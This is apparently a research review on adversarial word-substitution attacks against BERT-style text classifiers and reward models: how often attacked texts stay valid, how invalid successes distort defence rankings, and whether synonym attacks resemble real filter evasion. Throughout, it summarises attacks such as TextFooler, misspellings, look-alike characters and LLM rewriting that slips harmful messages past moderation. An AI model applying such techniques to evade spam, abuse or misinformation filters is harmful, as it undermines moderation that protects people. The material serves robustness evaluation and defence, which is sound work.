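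Other sources of replacements did worse. For each word that TextFooler had changed, Chiang and Lee collected 30 candidates from its vector space. On average, 1.2 of these were synonyms of the word in any sense, and 0.2 were synonyms that fitted the context. BERT's predictions for a masked word contained an average of 0.4 synonyms, of which 0.1 fitted the context.

These counts are probably too harsh. The method used software to choose the sense of each original word and WordNet to define its synonyms, so a reader might accept some of the swaps it rejects. The candidate lists also show what an attack could choose from before any constraints applied.

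However, the constraints don't reliably remove the bad candidates. Word-vector similarity separated synonyms from antonyms almost perfectly, but it did poorly at identifying synonyms with the right sense. The sentence encoder gave nearly the same similarity whether words were swapped for antonyms or synonyms. Even when random common words replaced up to ten words of a news item, similarity stayed at roughly 0.80 or above, close to the thresholds that attacks use.

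The grammar checker LanguageTool missed most wrong verb forms in a test by Chiang and Lee. They put an average of 4.4 into each of 1,039 clean news items, and the tool reported about one error per item. This exposes a weakness in the stricter version of TextFooler that Morris and colleagues built, which uses LanguageTool to check grammar. Its high similarity thresholds favour different forms of the same word, which keep the meaning but are often ungrammatical, and LanguageTool misses many of them.

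Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust!*, asked people whether they agreed that individual word swaps preserved the meaning. For each of four attacks, ten workers rated 100 swaps, shown with the surrounding words. The average rating was at least "somewhat agree" for 24% of TextFooler's swaps, 13% of PWWS's, 7% of BERT-Attack's and 3% of BAE's.

The paper then estimates how many whole texts are valid, which it defines as containing only valid swaps. If a share *q* of swaps is valid and an attack changes *i* words with probability p(i), then

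share of valid texts = Σ p(i) × qⁱ

If each swap has a 24% chance of being valid (*q* = 0.24), a text with two swaps is valid 5.8% of the time, and one with three swaps 1.4%. Averaged over the number of swaps each attack actually made, about 4% of TextFooler's texts and 1% of BAE's are valid. The paper's claim that 96% to 99% of attacks don't preserve meaning comes from these averages.

The formula treats the swaps in a text as independent. Hauser and colleagues think this makes the estimate optimistic, since readers are less likely to accept several changes together than each one alone. But valid swaps may cluster in certain texts, which would raise the true share. At the extreme, if every text had either only valid swaps or no valid ones, the share would be 24%.

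### Meaning or label

In *Preserving Semantics in Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Herel, Cisneros and Mikolov (2022) avoided the independence assumption by asking five fluent English speakers whether the whole original and altered texts had similar meanings. The speakers rated 100 successful TextFooler attacks on each of four datasets. The table compares the results with the other estimates for the same attack.

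| Study | What readers judged | Texts | Valid (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hauser and colleagues | Meaning, swap by swap | AG News, Yelp | About 4 (estimated) |
| Herel and colleagues | Meaning of the whole text | Yelp | 8 |
| | | Offensive tweets | 27 |
| | | Hate-speech tweets | 39 |
| | | Rotten Tomatoes | 43 |
| Dyrmishi and colleagues | Positive or negative | Short reviews | 86 (originals: 89) |
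| Mozes and colleagues | Positive or negative | IMDB | 93 |

The studies disagree much less than their headlines suggest. TextFooler usually damages the meaning of a review but leaves its overall sentiment recognisable. Length probably affects the two measures in opposite ways. A long review gives the attack more chances to change some detail, so its exact meaning rarely survives, but it also contains more evidence of whether the writer liked the film.

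The question readers are asked also explains part of the gap between independent studies and the favourable checks in papers that introduce attacks. In *TF-Attack* (2024), for instance, ten crowdworkers labelled 93% of original IMDB reviews correctly and 87% of altered ones. This check tested labels, and its result resembles TextFooler's in the independent studies. *PromptRobust* asked five volunteers about meaning and reports that they accepted at least 85% of its altered prompts. However, its attacks change instructions, and the researchers had tuned the attacks to preserve meaning.

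In a benchmark of classifiers, the most important requirement is that each text's label is still correct after the attack. A news item about football is still correctly labelled as sports even if the attack has garbled the score. Requiring the attack to preserve meaning is stricter, and suits claims about an attacker who must still get a particular message across.

### Language models as judges

Asking people is slow, so researchers have begun to ask language models instead. *Can Large Language Models Be an Alternative to Human Evaluations?* (2023) had models rate attacked news titles from 1 to 5, with separate questions about fluency and preserved meaning. More recent papers report how closely such a judge agrees with people, usually as Cohen's kappa:

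κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

In *Eliciting Intrinsic Hallucinations in LLMs via Semantically Equivalent Adversarial Attacks* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judged whether altered prompts kept their meaning. On 150 examples, it agreed with each of two human annotators about as well as they agreed with each other. Its kappa was 0.68 with one and 0.64 with the other, compared with 0.63 between the two annotators. For paraphrased prompts in *Brittlebench*, GPT-4o had a weighted kappa of 0.68 with the average of three experts, compared with 0.71 among the experts themselves.

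Neither result shows that a judge would detect the invalid texts in a word substitution benchmark. The judge in *Brittlebench* found only five failures among 2,400 samples, so a judge that accepted every sample would have given almost the same answers. Attacks such as BAE produce far more invalid texts, and the texts are invalid in different ways.

Using the judge as a constraint inside the attack is also risky, because the search would then keep texts that the judge wrongly accepts, as it already does with LanguageTool and the sentence encoder. It is safer to apply the judge after the attack, ask it for a label without showing it the original, and have people check a sample.

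### What invalid texts do to a score

Suppose a model has clean accuracy *c* and accuracy under attack *r*, and a share *s* of the successful attacks changed the true label. The model may have been right to change its answer on those texts. Removing them from the attacker's successes gives

corrected accuracy ≤ r + s × (c − r)

In the TextDefender results for AG News, undefended BERT had an accuracy of 94.5% on clean texts and 19.1% under the TextFooler attack, so the attack succeeded on 75.4% of all texts. If 30% of those successes were invalid, BERT's true accuracy under attack could be as high as 19.1 + 0.30 × 75.4 = 41.7%.

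This is an upper limit because the correction counts every rejected success as a permanent failure for the attacker. An attack stops at the first text that fools the classifier. If a human check had rejected that text, the search could have continued and might have found a valid one a few swaps later. Mozes and colleagues' figures for TextFooler suggest that such valid texts often exist. Rerunning the attack with the rejected texts excluded would show how far the true figure is below the limit.

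The size of the correction depends heavily on the definition of validity:

| Share of successes that are invalid | Basis | Upper limit for BERT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | Labels, TextFooler, allowing for readers' ordinary errors | 22 |
| 14% | Labels, TextFooler, no allowance | 30 |
| 30% | Close to the raw figure for all nine attacks | 42 |
| 96% | Every swap must preserve meaning | 91 |

The shares in the first three rows come from reviews, since none of these studies asked people to label attacked news items. Even 14% may be too high for labels on AG News, because a clumsy synonym seldom changes an article's topic.

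### Does the ranking change, or only the level?

If the invalid share is the same for every defence, the correction raises all the scores and narrows the gaps. If that share were 30%, FreeLB++ would rise from 51.5% to at most 64.6% on the same test, and its lead over undefended BERT would shrink from 32 points to 23. Two defences could then change rank only if their scores were already close and their clean accuracy differed.

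The ranking is easier to overturn when the share of invalid successes differs between defences. In the same results, augmentation kept 38.6% accuracy under attack and DNE 28.7%. If 10% of the successes against augmentation and 30% of those against DNE were invalid, the upper limits would be 44.2% and 48.3%, and DNE would rank higher. Large leads are harder to overturn. For undefended BERT to match FreeLB++, 43% of the successes against BERT would have to be invalid, even if every success against FreeLB++ were valid.

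There is reason to expect the share of invalid texts among successful attacks to differ between defences. A stronger defence may force the attack to make more or worse word swaps, so more of the remaining successes would be invalid and the benchmark would understate the defence. But Dyrmishi and colleagues found no link between the number of changed words and the share of texts that readers labelled correctly. Invalid texts can also favour a bad defence. If an attack changes "hardly memorable" to "just memorable", a classifier that has learned to ignore such words keeps its answer and gets credit for it, though the meaning has changed.

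The nearest thing to direct evidence comes from Hauser and colleagues, who tested a defence under five versions of TextFooler's constraints. The defence adds training texts in which random near-synonyms replace important words. On AG News, it cut the attack's success rate from 88.8% to 55.6% under the loosest version, but only from 7.5% to 4.5% under the strictest. The defended model did better than the undefended one under all five versions on both AG News and Yelp, and on AG News the defence prevented 35% to 52% of the successful attacks under each version. However, this compares one defence with none, and a ranking of several similar defences could change much more with the constraints.

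To measure the share of successful attacks on each defence that are invalid, researchers would need people to label the altered texts without knowing the defence or the original text. With a sample of 200 texts per defence, they could estimate an invalid share of 30% to within about six percentage points, and the corrected accuracy of a model as weak as undefended BERT to within about five. That is precise enough to test the large leads in the TextDefender results, but not the many gaps of two or three points.

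## Is imperceptible word substitution the right thing to defend against?

Even if every altered text kept its correct label, a word substitution benchmark might still test defences against the wrong kind of attacker. Most of these attacks try to change few words and avoid notice, a goal researchers took from work on images, although a changed word is always visible. Critics argue that people who evade spam, abuse and misinformation filters only need readers to understand the message, so they don't have to hide their changes. Supporters reply that a sound classifier should handle synonyms correctly whoever the attacker is.

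### What a real attacker may submit

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues (2018), in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research*, made the general case against small changes, mostly with images in mind. They found much the same rules in well over fifty defence papers and asked which real attackers would have to follow them. They sort attackers by what they may submit:

| The attacker may submit | Example |
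|---|---|
| A given input, with changes nobody could detect | None found |
| A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | An illegal stream of a pay-per-view boxing match |
| Anything that looks or sounds genuine to a person | Harmless-sounding audio that gives orders to a voice assistant |
| Anything that carries a certain content | Spam, malware |
| Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

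Word substitution falls between the first two rows. The attacker starts from a fixed text and must keep its meaning while making few, inconspicuous changes. A spammer faces neither restriction and can write a new advertisement from scratch.

Some attacks don't need to go unnoticed. People watching a pirated boxing match, like readers of a pirated PDF, are on the attacker's side and will put up with a badly cropped picture. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019), a survey, argues that practical attacks must escape notice because people and grammar checkers easily catch invalid words and faulty syntax. That is true where someone inspects the text and would act on anything odd, as a teacher might with an essay, but not for an insult that its target understands despite the misspelling.

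Singh and colleagues (2026), who still aim for the fewest possible changes, give the example of software that advises investors based on the sentiment of reviews. An attacker might well want human readers to notice nothing. But an attacker who can publish reviews could also write a new one instead of altering a few words in an old one.

Gilmer and colleagues also describe the "test set attack", in which the attacker submits ordinary, unaltered inputs until the classifier gets one wrong. A defence that lowers clean accuracy makes this easier. In the TextDefender results on IMDB, ASCC raised BERT's error rate on unaltered reviews from 7.9% to 12.2%. Someone submitting random reviews would therefore need about eight attempts on average to find a mistake, instead of 13.

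Ian Goodfellow, who co-wrote the paper, disagrees. He argues that the number of errors matters less than how easily an attacker can find them, repeat them and use them against other models. By that standard, synonym attacks are a serious problem for a classifier that shows its scores to outsiders, since TextFooler finds errors in a few hundred queries.

Spam filtering is also a repeated game, in which the operator sees earlier attacks and can retrain on them. The advance knowledge of attacks that data augmentation relied on in TextDefender is therefore often realistic for a spam filter, although the attacker can then switch to another attack.

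### Simple attacks on security tasks

Chen, Gao and colleagues (2022) applied the argument to text in *Why Should Adversarial Perturbations be Imperceptible?* Only three of the eleven attack papers they surveyed used a security task, such as detecting fake news or hate speech. They object to the common assumptions that attackers can read the classifier's scores, need to hide their changes, can make hundreds of queries and know language technology. They rank fooling the filter, keeping the harmful meaning and using few queries as an attacker's main goals. They put small changes and good grammar second, though they accept that spam and fake news work better when they are fluent.

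Their benchmark, Advbench, has ten datasets covering misinformation, fake reviews, abuse, spam and leaks of sensitive information. They trained BERT on each and gave the attacks only the predicted class. Besides four word substitution attacks, they ran DeepWordBug, which misspells words, and their own ROCKET, which combines simple misspellings with unrelated added words. The table gives success rates in percent for one dataset per task. The last column gives annotators' ratings, from 0 to 2, of how well the altered texts kept their abusive meaning.

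| Attack | Unreliable news | Amazon reviews | Hate speech | Spam | Sensitive emails | Abusive meaning kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TextFooler | 0.4 | 9.0 | 10.4 | 0.2 | 23.9 | 0.87 |
| PWWS | 1.3 | 18.8 | 9.9 | 0.3 | 46.0 | 0.94 |
| BERT-Attack | 7.0 | 43.0 | 56.8 | 2.2 | 90.3 | 0.35 |
| PSO | 0.9 | 23.8 | 66.9 | 0.9 | 79.6 | 0.69 |
| DeepWordBug (stronger setting) | 0.2 | 12.4 | 85.4 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 1.03 |
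| ROCKET | 7.2 | 38.7 | 72.4 | 1.1 | 84.5 | 1.98 |

ROCKET and BERT-Attack each had the higher success rate on five of the ten datasets. But BERT-Attack used 6 to 72 times as many queries, and it usually destroyed the abusive meaning the attacker wanted to convey.

The comparison puts word substitution at a disadvantage, because TextFooler and the other three attacks normally rely on the classifier's scores, which were unavailable here. TextFooler succeeded on at most 24% of texts, whereas it usually fools an undefended BERT on most of them. Some substitution attacks need only the predicted class, and Chen and colleagues list one in their survey but didn't test it. Their results show that TextFooler works poorly for an attacker without scores, but they don't rule out other ways for such an attacker to use synonyms.

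ROCKET isn't entirely realistic either. The hate-speech tweets average 14 words, but ROCKET's altered versions differed from the originals by an average of 1,083 characters, mostly added filler. An ordinary tweet can hold only 280 characters, so a length limit would have stopped this version of the attack without any change to the classifier.

Spam detection is the critics' best example of a task with real attackers, but no attack on an undefended BERT classifier succeeded on more than 6.5% of texts in either spam dataset.

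Chen and colleagues also tested one defence, which replaces rare words with more common ones. On hate speech, it restored the correct answer for 85% of TextFooler's successful attacks, but only 17% of BERT-Attack's and 13% of ROCKET's. The defence was built to find swapped words, so it unsurprisingly did poorly on misspellings, and a spelling corrector might have done better. Still, the result shows that a defence can work well against TextFooler and poorly against other attacks.

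The paper concedes that well-made substitutions are still useful for testing how models handle unfamiliar wording, explaining the models' behaviour and training them. But it objects to calling such tests evidence of security.

### What a synonym test can establish

A forum essay, *Why study perturbative adversarial attacks?*, says half-mockingly that small changes are popular because they are convenient, since researchers can define them in one short equation and need no knowledge of the subject matter. This convenience also has scientific merit. Two groups can run the same attack under the same limits and compare results, and a finite list of swaps makes a proof of robustness possible. Both benefits depend on the quality of the list, and human readers reject many of the swaps that attacks make.

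The stronger argument does not depend on there being an attacker. If replacing "film" with "movie" leaves the correct label of a review unchanged, a classifier that labels the two versions differently must be wrong about at least one of them. That is a fault in the classifier whether the text comes from an attacker or from a reviewer who prefers one word.

The same reasoning shows what a synonym test can say about security. Suppose every swap in the test keeps the text's content. The swaps are then only some of the changes open to an attacker who may do anything that keeps the content, so

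accuracy against all content-preserving changes ≤ accuracy against the swaps

A defence's score on valid swaps is therefore an upper limit on its score against an attacker with more freedom. If it scores low on valid swaps, it must also score low against that attacker, but even if it scores high, it could do far worse against them. Defences may also rank differently, so the best one against synonyms may not be the best against everything else.

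Using a benchmark score to judge a deployed filter assumes that real attackers have the same access to the classifier as the benchmark's simulated attackers. A filter that returns only a decision, and blocks senders after repeated rejections, could be much safer than its benchmark score suggests.

### Robustness to meaning

La Malfa and Kwiatkowska (2021), in *The King is Naked*, accept that classifiers need robustness but think that word lists capture too little of language. A model may classify "the movie was good" correctly under every allowed swap and still fail on "an enjoyable thriller". They propose testing linguistic rules instead. A rule *R* turns a text *s* into a set of new texts, for example by negating it. If the model's accuracy on the task is *p*, it is robust to the rule for that text when

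average accuracy on R(s) ≥ p − τ

where τ is a small tolerance. The correct label can change, so "the movie was not good" should now get a negative answer. This catches a weakness that synonym tests reward. A classifier that ignores most words will survive most swaps, but it can't follow a negation.

The drawback is that someone has to know the right label for each new text. The definition relies on a hypothetical oracle that is never wrong, but in practice La Malfa and Kwiatkowska used sentence templates with known labels for negation, mixed sentiment and sarcasm. Templates are easy to repeat, but they cover only a few ways of expressing each idea.

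The small networks scored about 90% on SST-2's ordinary test sentences but only 40% to 48% on the negation templates, no better than guessing between two classes. BERT scored 79% on negation, 70% on mixed sentiment and 84% on sarcasm. Adding examples of negation to the training data raised the LSTMs' accuracy on negation from 48% to 64% but lowered their accuracy on sarcasm from 56% to 48%.

They also trained networks with interval bound propagation (IBP) and found no reliable benefit. For the simplest networks, accuracy on negation was 40% after ordinary training and 39% or 42% after IBP, depending on the size of the boxes. On mixed sentiment, their accuracy fell from 47% to below 30%. Convolutional networks improved on negation, from 38% to at most 50%.

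The paper interprets this as a failure of robustness in the classical sense, but the experiment is a weak test of that. The boxes extended at most 0.01 from each word along any coordinate, in a space about 3.17 across, so they probably contained hardly any other words. Jia and colleagues used boxes large enough to cover synonyms, but there is no reason to expect either kind to teach negation, because ignoring synonym substitutions and noticing "not" are separate skills, both of which a good sentiment classifier needs.

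### Does robustness carry over to other attacks?

The choice of attack would matter less if training against synonyms also protected against typos, rewording and inserted text. Results with images suggest that protection may not carry over in this way. Gilmer and colleagues tested what was then the best defence for recognising handwritten digits by changing only the unimportant background pixels, by as much as they liked. The defended model failed every time. Drawing random lines across the digits also fooled it, after a median of six queries.

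The most systematic evidence for text comes from Tamber and colleagues, who trained each of their text-scoring models against one kind of attack at a time and then tested it against the others. The table shows their medium-strength results for the search reranker and the chatbot reward model. For word swaps and simple edits (typos and duplicated, deleted or reordered words), it shows the average number of edits per attack, where higher is better. For inserted sentences, it shows the percentage that raised a text's score, where lower is better.

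| Training | Reranker: simple edits | Word swaps | Inserted sentences (%) | Reward model: simple edits | Word swaps | Inserted sentences (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 122 | 88 | 21.1 | 98 | 49 | 2.3 |
| Simple edits | 270 | 115 | 23.0 | 256 | 71 | 1.8 |
| Gradient-guided token swaps | 202 | 111 | 21.8 | 226 | 76 | 2.0 |
| PGD | 168 | 91 | 20.1 | 148 | 66 | 2.0 |
| Inserted text | 112 | 83 | 0.2 | 163 | 74 | 0.03 |
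| Paraphrases | 114 | 88 | 21.1 | 128 | 61 | 2.2 |
| All except paraphrases | 273 | 116 | 0.3 | 276 | 83 | 0.03 |

Robustness carried over between swaps and typos. Training on token swaps raised the number of simple edits needed to attack the reranker from 122 to 202, and training on simple edits also helped against swaps. PGD, the method in the table most similar to FreeLB, also helped, but usually by less.

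Little of this protection extended to inserted text. Stronger training on simple edits tended to make the reranker slightly worse at resisting insertions (the rank correlation between training strength and successful insertions was 0.32). With the reward model, however, training on inserted text helped against swaps more than PGD did, so the pattern of transfer differs between models.

These correlations measure how consistent an effect is, and a consistent effect can still be small. For the retriever, insertions succeeded less often as PGD training got stronger (a correlation of −0.58), but medium-strength training lowered their success rate only from 31.2% to 28.2%.

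The experiments are only indirect evidence about synonym attacks, because the swaps needn't preserve meaning, and 88 of them may have made some passages relevant. Tamber and colleagues also trained on paraphrases but didn't attack with them, so their finding that paraphrase training gives little protection doesn't show whether resistance to swaps protects against rewording.

Studies of classifiers suggest the same about typos. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) tests spam detection on whole families of changes left out of training, as Gilmer and colleagues had recommended. Robustness to inserted characters carried over to five related kinds of change with a gap of at most 2.3 percentage points. The gap was 19.8 points for look-alike characters, which change the underlying code but barely change how the text looks. These characters are the closest thing in text to an invisible change,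 and using them doesn't involve synonyms.

The results in *destroR* are more encouraging. According to the paper, training Bangla classifiers on one attack also made other attacks less successful, and training on all five worked best. Paraphrases succeeded 16.4% of the time after training on paraphrases alone and 14.1% after training on all five attacks. But every published rate comes from a model that had already had some adversarial training, so the rates don't show how much that training protected a model against an attack it had never seen.

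### What evaders do, and what rewriting changes

The claim that real evaders ignore synonyms is stated more confidently than the evidence warrants. Chen and colleagues illustrate it with five Chinese social media messages that rely on altered characters and irrelevant words, and they based their rules partly on practitioners' experience and their own intuition. *An Evaluation of Chat Safety Moderations in Roblox* (2026) has better evidence, but only from one platform. Its researchers read the chat histories of the game service's users to see how they adapted their language to moderation. But they concentrated on users with at least seven masked messages, so people who evaded the filter without being caught are probably under-represented.

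Some evaders do need their text to read well, such as people passing off machine-written text as their own. In *GenAI Content Detection Task 3* (2025), a competition for detectors of such text, participants had the attack code and could prepare for it. Most attacks then became easy to resist, but synonym swaps and paraphrases remained among the three hardest, with detection scores of 61.3% and 60.6%. Look-alike characters were the hardest, at 49.2%, though the organisers suggest that cleaning the text before classification would help. Synonym swaps and paraphrases therefore still matter for this task.

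Language models have also made one of the critics' assumptions outdated. In 2022, Chen and colleagues thought attacks that rephrase whole sentences were unlikely in practice, because they required a paraphrasing model and some expertise. Now anyone with a chatbot can reword a passage. *EvoHarmBench* (2026) uses a language model to rewrite harmful messages repeatedly and tests whether they can pass moderation while people still recognise their intent. A rewritten passage may share few words with the original, so neither a synonym list nor a cap on changed words describes what the attacker did.

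A benchmark with fixed rules can still model a plausible attacker. *Verifying the robustness of automatic credibility assessment* builds its tests on four misinformation tasks and states what the attacker knows and wants in each of two scenarios. A comparable test of a filter that uses a defence such as FreeLB would measure errors on unattacked text from the filter's own traffic, show the attacker only the filter's decisions, and include rewritten and inserted text that the defence had not seen in training.
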